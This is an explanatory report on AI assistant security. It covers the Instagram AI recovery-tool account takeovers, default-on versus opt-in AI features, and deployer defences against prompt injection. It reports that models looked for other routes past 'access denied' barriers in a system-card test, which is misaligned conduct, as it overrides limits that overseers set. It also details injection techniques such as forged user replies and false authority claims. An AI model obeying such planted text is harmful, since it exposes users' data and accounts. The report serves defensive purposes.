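The cause matters for responsibility because it affects which excuses a company can make. If Meta's AI had fallen for a clever new attack, Meta could have said that nobody yet knows how to prevent such attacks completely, and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre would agree. Meta instead says that its system failed to compare two email addresses. This explanation protects the reputation of its AI, but it means Meta can't argue that the danger was new.

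The cause also affects what Meta has to repair. If the bug was the whole problem, Meta can correct the check and switch the tool back on. If the assistant is also open to persuasion, correcting the check is enough only as long as the assistant cannot bypass it.

Either way, Meta is responsible, because it ran the assistant, the recovery system and the accounts. If one firm supplied the chatbot and another ran the accounts, they would have good reason to argue over whose part had failed.

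### What locked-out users stood to gain

Before the assistant, recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to The CyberSec Guru, as quoted by Krebs on Security. Meanwhile, a small shop might be unable to reach its customers, and a thief might be writing to the owner's friends under the owner's name. A tool that cuts the wait to minutes is very useful, and anyone with an account might need it one day. Meta also has a reasonable case for not asking each account holder first, because people who are locked out can't open their settings to turn on a recovery tool.

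It is hard to say how much the tool helped, because neither of two Meta announcements gives the number of owners it let back into their accounts. In December 2025, Meta reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. A relative rise of 30% could mean that 13 people in a hundred got their accounts back instead of 10, or 78 instead of 60. The figure also predates the tool's wider launch and covers changes to account recovery in general. In March, Meta added that most people who gave feedback on the assistant reported a positive experience, but people still locked out may not have been able to give any.

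The missing check would have caused many users almost no inconvenience. Someone who had forgotten a password but could still read their email would have received the reset link at their usual address. But a strict comparison of addresses shuts out people who can't use the email address on file, perhaps because it belonged to a former employer or because a hacker changed it. These users most need help from support, and they need another way to prove who they are, such as the optional video selfie that Meta introduced in 2025. That proof is becoming less reliable if the reports about AI-generated selfies are right.

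So there is a trade-off between helping the people who are hardest to identify and protecting everyone else. That doesn't excuse what happened here, because Meta's tool sent a link to any address it received. It didn't balance the needs of the two groups, since it had no way of distinguishing between them.

The incident also left users locked out of their accounts, the problem the tool was supposed to solve. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. CPO Magazine quotes one user who spent six hours trying and received four broken links in a row from Meta's support AI. Because Meta had to switch the recovery tool off, honest users who were locked out could no longer use it either.

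### What followed

Meta told the attorneys general that it would correct the check before relaunching the tool and would review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. A week later, it notified users that it had fixed the bug. It does not appear to have announced a relaunch since. In September 2026, Meta's product page still advertised the support assistant, including password resets and help for selected logged-out users in the US and Canada. The page did not mention the takeovers. It described the assistant's actions as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram", so the page doesn't show whether the Instagram recovery tool is back.

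Law firms started looking for clients within days. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, for example, invites victims to get in touch about a possible class action but names no filed case. No lawsuit over these takeovers was publicly known by early December 2026. The parties in an older suit, brought by Facebook users whom hackers had locked out, were still arguing over dismissal at the end of June, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026).

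Meta notified at least four states (California, Maine, Nebraska and Vermont). No regulator seems to have announced an inquiry into the takeovers, though one could be under way privately.

There is also no sign that Meta compensated the victims. According to Maine's listing, Meta offered them no identity theft protection. Its notice to them contained security advice, an email address for questions and an apology for "any concern this incident may have caused".

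## Do firms ask first or switch AI features on by default, and what difference does it make?

Meta never asked Instagram users whether its recovery tool should be able to act on their accounts. Other companies, including Microsoft, ask users about some AI features but not others. For one feature, Microsoft reversed its decision on whether to ask before releasing it to customers.

### Recall

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for its new Copilot+ PCs, which have a processor built for AI. Recall regularly takes screenshots so that the owner can later search for anything they have seen on the screen. According to The Record's *Microsoft reverses course, makes Recall feature opt-in only after security backlash*, Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June, switched on by default.

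Security researchers found ways around the feature's protections within days, and some released a program, Total Recall, that extracted and displayed the data it had stored. That data could include emails and Teams messages the user had deleted, and Signal messages that were supposed to disappear. Kevin Beaumont, a security expert who used to work at Microsoft, found a way to automate stealing the data.

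An attacker still had to get malware onto the computer first, but Recall then gave them far more to steal. The researchers were worried about attackers who already had access to the device. Microsoft's assurance that the screenshots stayed on the device and were never sent to the company was a good answer to a privacy complaint, but it didn't address this risk.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Microsoft gave in. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) lists the changes:

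- Recall would stay off unless the user chose to turn it on during set-up.
- Users had to enrol in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric sign-in, and prove they were present before searching their history.
- The computer would decrypt the pictures only after that check, and Microsoft also encrypted the search index.
- On 13 June Microsoft postponed the general release and sent Recall to its Windows Insiders, people who test early versions of Windows.

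Only the first of these changes involves asking users. If Microsoft had made Recall opt-in and stopped there, fewer people would have had screenshots stored on their computers, but a thief could have stolen them from those who opted in as easily as before.

Microsoft let an employer's administrator block Recall but not switch it on for anyone, telling users that "the choice to enable saving snapshots is solely yours."

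### Agents in Windows

Microsoft did not apply that rule to its next big Windows feature, Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in a person's apps and works on their files. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft's October announcement of the feature, warned that prompt injection could lead an agent to steal data or install malware. It also said the feature would be off until "the user" turned it on, but only an administrator can do this, and the change applies to everyone on the device.

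Even after an administrator turns the setting on, an agent starts a task only when a person selects "Take Action", according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows Copilot Actions begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025). Someone who shares the computer and never does this faces little risk from the agent, except to files they leave in shared folders. In the first preview, however, agents got read and write access to folders such as Documents as soon as the setting was on. Microsoft added the permission request for these folders only in December.

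In its December 2025 update, Microsoft still described the setting as a preview that was off by default. It has since added agents elsewhere in Windows, mostly on the same terms. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* reports that the taskbar agents introduced in April 2026 were optional and off by default. In October, Microsoft said in *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* that Copilot would be able to act on a person's PC "with your permission".

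The 2026 version of Windows 11, 26H2, has an exception. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, describes an agent that replaces the old search box in the Settings app. The user says what they want to change, and the agent finds the setting and changes it. Citing the technology site Neowin, Miranda reports that people with the Home and Pro editions, which most consumer PCs come with, can't turn off this agent or the connectors through which agents reach files and control parts of the PC. Microsoft offers off switches for both only in the editions for large organisations and schools. Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI* confirms this for one of the connector controls, but notes that some of these settings are still under development.

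A feature that users can't turn off can still ask permission before it acts. An agent needs explicit permission to read or change local files, and Microsoft said in its documentation for an earlier version that the Settings agent changes settings only with the user's permission. These limits make the missing off switch less alarming. The arrangement is still backwards, because a company with its own security staff can remove the agent altogether, while a family with a Home edition has to judge each request as it comes.

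Some users expect optional AI features to be switched on by default later. TechRadar quoted this common suspicion in the headline of *'Opt-in always becomes opt-out later'*, about Microsoft's plan to offer Copilot in the Windows search box as an optional extra. But the change isn't always toward opt-out, since Microsoft switched Recall from opt-out to opt-in.

### Gmail

According to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025), the complaint in *Thele v. Google* alleges that Google switched Gemini from opt-in to on by default for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts around 10 October 2025. The plaintiff, Thomas Thele, says he never turned the setting on and nobody told him about the change.

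Google reportedly says that it doesn't use the content of Gmail messages to train Gemini. This responds to accusations made on social media, but it doesn't address whether Google changed Gmail users' settings in October. That change remains an allegation, and in December 2025 the National Law Review described the truth of Thele's claims as untested.

### Browsers and messaging apps

Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced a single switch for version 148 of the browser, due on 24 February 2026. It blocks "current and future generative AI features", so a user who wants none of them doesn't have to check the settings after every update. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* lists what the switch covers, including website translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, link previews and a sidebar chatbot. PhoneArena's *Firefox is getting an upgrade you'll definitely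 wish your default browser had* adds that Firefox stops showing reminders about these features when the switch is on, and that Google's Chrome has no comparable switch.

Mozilla and its users disagreed about whether to call Firefox's AI features opt-in. Chipp.in quotes a Mozilla developer's promise that all of them would be. In Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged*, a user replies that a company with a "kill switch" as its official control should stop saying "opt-in", because "this is clearly opt-out". Both sides have a point, since a chatbot can be in the sidebar from the first day and do nothing until somebody types a question. The security risk depends on when the software starts reading text that a stranger may have written. Software that displays a summary unprompted has already read the page, unlike a chatbot that nobody has opened.

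The same distinction applies to messaging apps. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how apps push AI on people, shows that Snapchat and Messages list an assistant among a person's contacts even if they never write to it. Strava, an exercise-tracking app, introduced AI comments on workouts with no way to turn them off. The study's objections to such designs are mainly environmental. An unwanted contact may be irritating, but it adds little to the attack surface unless it can read the other conversations.

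| Feature | At launch | Who could change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, as planned in May 2024 | On | The user |
| Recall, as revised in June 2024 | Off | The user (an employer could only block it) |
| Gemini in Gmail, October 2025 | On, according to the complaint | The user |
| Copilot Actions in Windows, November 2025 | Off | An administrator, for everyone on the device |
| AI features in Firefox, February 2026 | Disputed | The user, with one switch for all of them |
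| Settings agent in Windows 11 26H2 | On | Only organisations with certain editions |

### How much does a default change?

Defaults make a large difference on average. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, on matters such as retirement savings and organ donation. Where the choice was a simple yes or no, preselecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. With an effect of that size, if 30 in 100 customers would turn on an email assistant themselves, about 57 would have it if the company turned it on for them.

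The effect varied widely around the average. In 46 of the datasets the default clearly had the expected effect, in ten there was no clear effect, and in two it had the opposite effect. Effects were larger for consumer choices, and when people took the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs that they would have to give up. An assistant that an email company has already switched on could easily seem like both. The 27 points are a rough guide at best, though, because the search for studies ended in May 2017, long before anyone had an assistant like Copilot in their inbox.

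Time pressure seems to explain part of the variation in how strongly defaults influence choices. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, and combined the results with four pilot studies. Defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, but this advantage was trivial or disappeared when they had more time.

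Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie notices on a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019, with 82,890 visitors who didn't know they were in an experiment. Those who responded to a notice decided quickly, typically within four to eight seconds. Far more visitors interacted with a notice in the bottom left corner (37.1%) than with one in a narrow bar at the top (2.9%).

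In a second experiment, the researchers showed each of nine versions of the notice to about 4,000 visitors. Some versions had boxes already ticked or the "Accept" button highlighted. These design choices strongly affected what visitors chose (0.50 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). A company can therefore get many more people to agree without giving them a new reason to.

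The opposite result hardly shows that people considered cookies and refused them. About 85% of the shop's visitors normally left within ten seconds, and many of them probably left the box unticked without thinking about cookies. CookieFirst's *The vast majority of European web users prefer to refuse tracking cookies* nevertheless concludes from the same study that only 0.1% of people would accept all categories of cookies if they had a fair choice.

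*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that an opt-in law will produce far less disclosure of personal data than an otherwise identical opt-out law. It bases this on prospect theory, the finding that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. When tracking is the default, people have to pay for privacy, and few do. When privacy is the default, they want compensation for giving it up, and few accept what companies offer. The prediction is based on older experiments, not measurements of AI features.

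### Few people touch the switch

Companies publish little about how many people turn AI features off, but Mozilla has shared some figures. Its chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, told CNET that 1% of Firefox users had blocked all AI features and another 3% had turned off some of them, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so 1% could mean up to 2 million people who wanted no AI at all, though the switch exists only in the desktop version.

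The Next Web goes too far in concluding that people wanted the option but "did not want to use it". Some of the other 96% surely like having web pages translated, but others may never have opened the settings. Similarly, the same article reports that Firefox had recently added a free VPN, which encrypts browser traffic and which users have to sign up for. About a month after launch, it had 1.5 million signups, less than 1% of users, but that doesn't prove that the rest object to encryption.

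*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a paper on websites that opt out of AI training, uses the term *delegated consent* for a signal that expresses an intermediary's setting "unless the user changes it". A Gmail account's Gemini setting, whether on or off, may likewise reflect only Google's default.

### The case for switching features on

People's habit of leaving settings alone is also the best argument for turning features on by default. Copilot+ PCs come with several protections already running, including the antivirus program Defender and Pluton, a security processor that guards passwords and encryption keys. Few buyers have heard of Pluton, and those who haven't may well need it most. Asking first would respect buyers' choice, but most have no opinion on Pluton, many would never turn it on, and some would have their passwords stolen as a result.

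The Instagram takeovers show what can happen when a company leaves it to users to turn on a protection. According to Meta, every account the intruders got into lacked two-factor authentication. Meta couldn't have switched this on for everyone, because it requires a phone or an app that the user controls, but it could have pushed users much harder to set it up.

Turning some AI features on by default similarly helps people who would not have found them. A blind reader benefits from automatic descriptions of the images in a PDF, but may not discover that the browser can produce them if the feature is off and the setting is three menus down.

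Asking also has a drawback, because people get tired of it. If an email company asked separately about summaries, drafts, search and translation, customers might click through all four questions in half a minute, as they would with cookie notices, and the company would learn little from their answers. Windows has the same problem with its folder permissions. A user who is tired of the question can choose "Allow always", and from then on the agent can open those folders without asking.

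A request steers people if one answer is already filled in. *Bright patterns* steer people towards privacy with the methods companies normally use to get their data. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes an experiment with notices on which "Do Not Agree" was preselected. A company that ships a feature switched off is steering people too. It can avoid this by making customers choose yes or no before they continue, preferably when they aren't in a hurry.

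These arguments are much stronger for Pluton than for an assistant that reads the inbox. Pluton mainly makes passwords harder to steal. The assistant saves its owner some reading but gives strangers a new way to reach the mailbox, so a customer who never got round to turning it on has lost some convenience and avoided a risk. Many features fall somewhere in between, such as spam filters, which also have to read every message from strangers but which few people would give up.

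### What opt-in can't do for other people

Opt-in protects the person who is asked. With Meta's recovery tool, the person in the chat was often the attacker, who would have agreed. Asking would have helped only if Meta had asked account owners in advance whether an AI could reset their passwords. Going by the research on defaults, many would have kept whatever setting Meta chose, so Meta would still have decided for them. The tool would still have needed a working check.

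Making AI features opt-in reduces bystanders' exposure but doesn't give them a say. Suppose a woman regularly writes to 50 people. If an email assistant is on by default and 96% leave it on, as with Firefox, AI can read her messages in about 48 mailboxes. If the assistant is opt-in and 10% turn it on, that falls to about five, which gives an attacker far fewer places to find her messages. But if the 50 people decide independently, the chance that none of them has turned it on is only about 0.5% (0.9^50). Under either policy, at least one assistant can almost certainly read her mail without anyone having asked her.

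Recall is an even clearer case, because the bystander may have taken precautions. Someone who sends a disappearing message on Signal has decided that it shouldn't last, but if the recipient has Recall switched on, the computer may save a picture of the message while it is on the screen. Microsoft's revised version asks the recipient for consent and protects the picture better, but the sender still has no way to refuse.

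### Nobody has compared the harm

No published study seems to have tested whether attackers harm more people when a feature is on by default than when it is opt-in. The rollouts don't provide that evidence either. Microsoft never released the default-on version of Recall, so there is no record of harm from it to compare with the revised version, which also had better encryption. Gmail and Copilot Actions differ in almost every respect, so comparing them would reveal little about the effect of defaults.

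Switching a feature on by default very likely puts it into more accounts. In the email assistant example, the number nearly doubles, from 30 in 100 to 57. The harm could grow by less than that, because many of the extra 27 customers would rarely use the assistant, and an attack like EchoLeak works only on people who ask the assistant something. It could also grow by more, because people who turned the assistant on themselves may have read a warning and be more careful, and criminals have more reason to develop an attack that works on nearly twice as many mailboxes.

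A company could measure the difference by switching a new assistant on for a randomly chosen group of customers, asking another group before turning it on, and counting the successful attacks in each. Successful attacks may be so rare that the company would need millions of accounts to see a difference, but the largest email services have that many. Microsoft already releases Windows features in stages, so it would mainly have to choose the groups at random and publish the counts.

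## Which precautions can a deployer take, and how well do they work?

A company has to decide what an AI assistant can do once an attacker has fooled it, whether customers opted in or the company switched the assistant on for them. The strongest precautions limit the damage even if the attacker controls every word the model writes. Weaker ones make the model harder to fool but sometimes fail.

### Checks outside the model

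If an AI support agent can reset passwords, the company can let the language model judge whether the person in the chat owns the account, or it can leave that to ordinary code. In the second design, the model only passes on a request to reset the password for a certain username. The code then looks up the account and either sends the link to the email address on file or rejects the request. An attacker who manipulates the model still can't get the link, because the code doesn't use the conversation. Meta's recovery tool lacked this check.

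OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Security teams therefore have to verify whom the agent is acting for. A support agent's own credentials may work on every account on the platform, so the code has to check what this customer is allowed to do.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, apply the same principle to account recovery. The service must send a recovery code to an address it validated earlier, and it must notify the account holder. Instagram doesn't have to follow these guidelines, but they show that the precaution was standard practice before chatbots handled account recovery.

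The company can also restrict what the feature can reach. An assistant that summarises unread mail doesn't need access to ten years of old messages or permission to send new ones. If it can open only the last 30 days of mail, a successful attack exposes only that mail, and not the passport scan that the customer's brother sent her years ago. This is one of the few precautions that protect bystanders without anyone having to ask them anything. The drawback is that the assistant can't find an old hotel booking unless the customer opens the archive for that search.

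Official and industry sources largely agree that deployers should limit the harm a manipulated AI system can do. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. Its advice includes giving these applications only the access they need and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. Straiker, a security company, quotes Microsoft's advice to "reduce the agent's ability to cause harm even when successfully manipulated".

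Such limits have to hold when an agent tries to get around them, which can happen without any attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models ran into barriers such as an "access denied" error. The older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had removed its other safeguards for the test. Still, a company that blocks one route to a customer's files should assume that the agent may try others.

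### Keeping strangers' text away from powerful actions

Restricting access is not enough if the feature needs dangerous access to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can be tricked into sending secrets in an email that looks plausible. Some designs therefore limit how an agent can combine its abilities.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces an imaginary Email-Bot that reads new messages from anyone, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which reproduces the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

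- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It communicates externally or changes something, such as a setting.

Email-Bot can read mail from strangers, see the user's whole inbox and send replies on its own. The company could limit it to drafting replies, so that the user has to click to send each one. It could show the bot only mail from the user's contacts, though a criminal may have taken over a contact's account. Or it could have the bot sort strangers' mail without seeing the rest of the inbox, but then the bot couldn't check whether a proposed meeting clashes with an earlier one.

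Meta's diagram labels every combination of two properties "safe", but some are still risky. An assistant that can read the inbox but not send anything could still follow a stranger's instructions to tell its user that her bank has a new phone number. The company may also fail to notice that its assistant has one of the properties. In EchoLeak, Copilot could leak data by loading a picture, without a "send" button. Meta doesn't seem to have applied the rule to its own recovery tool, which took messages from anyone, had access to people's accounts and could change them.

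CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, lets an agent do more while controlling how information moves. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. Suppose the user asks her assistant to forward the plumber's latest invoice to her landlord.

1. A "privileged" model sees only her request and writes a plan: find the plumber's latest email, take out the invoice, look up the landlord in her contacts and send it.
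2. A "quarantined" model reads the plumber's email and extracts the invoice. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It records where each piece of data came from and applies the company's security policies before every action.

If the plumber's email contains an order to send her bank statements to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled by it, but the plan has no step for sending them. If the attacker swaps the landlord's address for another, the program's records show that the new address came from an untrusted email, and the program can block the message.

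CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, while completing about as many tasks as before. It also works without changes to the model, so a deployer that rents its model from another company can use it.

The main drawback is that the system has to write the plan before it reads the email. That works for forwarding an invoice, but not for "do whatever my accountant asks in her latest message". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email in which someone asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. If the agent may not rely on anything in the email, it will ignore the approval even when it is real. Another drawback is that CaMeL's program uses a form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the language's flexibility makes plans hard to analyse in advance and prevents strong guarantees about where information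 goes.

### Training the model to resist

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker built for this purpose. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained the attacker through self-play. The company then uses the attacks to train its main models, which have to resist them and still finish legitimate tasks. Users lose little, since the assistant keeps all its abilities.

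The results have improved quickly. The table shows how often planted instructions worked in tests from the summer and autumn of 2026.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
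| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The two OpenAI tests give quite different impressions of Astra. The internal figure of 0.21% comes from the kind of automated attacker OpenAI uses in training, so Astra may be better prepared for it than for other attackers' methods. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. It counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeded, which better reflects the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

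The Claude figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 tests, as reported by The Decoder. They look better than Astra's, but the two companies may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks or different safeguards, so this comparison alone isn't a sound basis for choosing a supplier.

Progress from one Claude model to the next can be uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model had become more resistant to instructions in web pages and tools, and less resistant to instructions in text that users paste in. An office worker who pastes a customer's letter into the chat for a summary may therefore be taking a risk that the headline results don't cover.

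There is less evidence on Google's latest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks, describes itself as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model is hard to attack but not immune. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding attacks that others missed.

A deployer also has to check which model it is getting. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, from the same family as Astra, failed in 2.87% of cases, about 14 times Astra's rate. Companies that summarise millions of emails a day have a strong reason to pick a cheap model. Cheap models are also improving, judging by *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

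A model's resistance to attack also depends on the product around it. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 57.1% of cases, even with extra safeguards. Models have improved a lot since then, but a good score on coding still doesn't mean that an assistant will resist attacks when it operates someone's mailbox.

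These percentages describe what happens once a skilled attacker has tried, not the chance that a real customer will lose data, as TechRepublic notes about the OpenAI figures. Small failure rates still matter when a feature is on by default. At 0.21%, an attacker who sent one planted email to each of a million mailboxes would get past about 2,100 assistants. The actual number could be close to zero or far higher, since the same email tends to work on the same model every time or hardly ever. The mail company could also easily notice a million similar emails.

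### Filters, and attacks that filters miss

A filter is a separate program that checks each message for planted instructions before the assistant reads it. It is easy to add and can stop crude attacks such as "ignore all previous instructions". If it is too strict, it also blocks legitimate mail.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails, arranged in pairs that differed by only one clause. One version falsely claimed authority, for example by saying that company policy had already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. The other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

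The filters had access only to the email, so this is weaker evidence against them than it sounds. Nobody can tell whether a claim of authorisation is true without knowing what the user authorised.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can make this problem worse. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model wrongly replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while SecAlign, a version with this training, replied to 88.2%. When researchers told both models to flag suspicious content in another set of emails, SecAlign again did worse, flagging 54.6% of the planted instructions compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model, although neither sent an email in response to them. SecAlign is one older model, so these results don't show that such training usually backfires.

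The two researchers then attacked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had again asked only for a summary, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email. Ordinary emails with a false claim of authority succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second AI write the emails, with access to the assistant's standing instructions, feedback after each attempt, and up to 45 attempts per scenario. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and the first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

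The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one case the assistant recognised the original email as a prompt injection, but after the attacker added a forged reply in which the user appeared to give permission, the assistant treated the permission as the user's own. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

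The 96.7% figure needs careful interpretation. Many of the emails the assistant sent would have been harmless confirmations, which are much less serious than a leaked bank statement. An attacker wouldn't normally see how someone else's assistant reacted, but could rehearse on their own account with the same service. The models also date from early 2026.

But newer models haven't clearly solved this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust to date on the external injection test, but also finds that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

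The same paper reports that a simple instruction reduced unauthorised messages. In 100 scenarios, an email thread combined an internal task that the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that she hadn't. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A deployer can easily add that requirement to the assistant's standing instructions for all users.

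Three models were also less likely to carry out requests beyond what the user had delegated when they had a history of legitimate requests to go by. They did so in 7% to 25% of cases with a history, compared with 30% to 36% without one. A user enrolled by default has given the assistant no history or instructions, so the deployer should start with the narrowest permissions and widen them only when the user asks for more.

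### Does this mean that attacks are unavoidable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. In the travel refund example, the email is the same whether the department head approved the refund or an attacker made the approval up, and the assistant has no way to check.

Because the assistant has the same information each time, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both situations. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*, and the assistant wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. To limit such attacks to a 5% success rate, the company has to refuse 95% of the honest requests that look like them. Better training can't help, because nothing in the email distinguishes the attack from the honest request.

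The argument depends on the assistant being unable to check a claim. If the company keeps a list of approved refunds, the assistant can consult it and tell the two situations apart. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved that indistinguishable situations always exist, since that depends on which checks the agent has, such as asking the user or consulting records. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents get more independence. That seems likely, but a deployer decides how much independence to give.

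Even if prompt injection has no complete solution, that doesn't make a missing identity check unavoidable, and a deployer can't use it to defend leaving one out. It may be impossible to tell from a chat message alone whether the sender owns the account, but Instagram had the owner's email address on file and only needed to compare it with the new address. Whether omitting such a check is negligent is a legal question.

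It is hard to verify someone who has lost access to both the account and the email address. The company may face two people who tell the same story, without any record to determine which of them is honest. It can still look for better evidence, or slow the process down to give the other person time to object.

### Asking a person to confirm

An assistant can also ask the user before it does something important. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, but each could be done safely. In half the tests, the model had a policy on when to get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase.

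For GPT-5.6 Sol, the confirmation policy reduced the share of tasks with a harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra caused harm less often to begin with, and the policy made little difference. Its harmful outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Confirmation therefore seems to help most with models that often cause harm without it, and more with unauthorised transactions than with data leaks.

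In this arrangement the model controls when the approval prompt appears, so an attacker who misleads it about the task may also mislead it about whether approval is necessary. Having ordinary code trigger the prompt is safer. OpenAI's Safe Url does this for web addresses, according to Blockchain News. When it detects that an address would carry data from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. This check targets the kind of leak that occurred in Copilot through image addresses.

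A confirmation question works better when it describes the specific action. The user has a fair chance of catching the attack if the question reads "Send these three bank statements to this address?", but almost none if it reads "Allow the assistant to continue?" People also get tired of confirming, so the company should ask only before actions that could do real harm.

A confirmation request also has to reach the right person. Before a support agent changes an account, the company needs to ask the account holder, through an address or device already on file, not just whoever is in the chat. Bystanders don't see the confirmation screen, so if a user's attachments include her brother's passport, she would have to notice it herself.

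### Launching carefully and limiting the damage

A company can release a feature to a few accounts first and monitor the results. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, restricting internal access at first before letting more staff use it. Monitoring software alerted people who could stop the model's work. OpenAI later extended monitoring to outside customers whenever the model uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. OpenAI designed this monitoring to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, but a deployer could use much the same method to detect hijacked assistants.

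A staged release usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If attackers take over one account in 100,000 each month, a month's trial with 10,000 accounts has about a 90% chance of showing no takeovers. Attackers may also wait until the feature reaches accounts worth stealing. The company therefore has to keep monitoring for attacks after the full launch.

**Logs** make this possible, provided that someone looks at them. For a recovery tool, the obvious number to track is resets sent to email addresses that the account has never used. The Instagram takeovers averaged about 450 a day if all the suspected ones were real. If Meta had set the tool to pause automatically after 100 such resets in a day, it would have stopped most of the takeovers and probably found the bug in the first week. Some locked-out users would have had to wait for a person to look at the alarm.

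**An off switch** has to stop the feature from acting, not just remove its button. It should also delete anything the feature has left behind, such as the instruction that CoSnitch planted in Copilot's memory. The company needs its own switch that turns the feature off for all users at once. Meta had one, but using it also shut out honest users. A company that depends on the feature should keep enough human staff to take over when it is off.

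**Delays** suit changes that an attacker needs to make quickly. Suppose a request to move an account to a new email address takes effect after 48 hours, and the company immediately sends a "cancel" link to the old address. An owner who still reads that mailbox can stop a thief by clicking it. An honest user who has lost the old address waits two days, which is annoying but far better than the weeks that recovery could take before. The company could skip the delay when the request comes from a phone the owner has used for years.

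**Reversal** works only for some kinds of harm. A company can restore an old password, a deleted calendar event or a stolen username, but it can't make a message private again once an intruder has read it. For actions that send data out, the precautions have to work before the data is sent.

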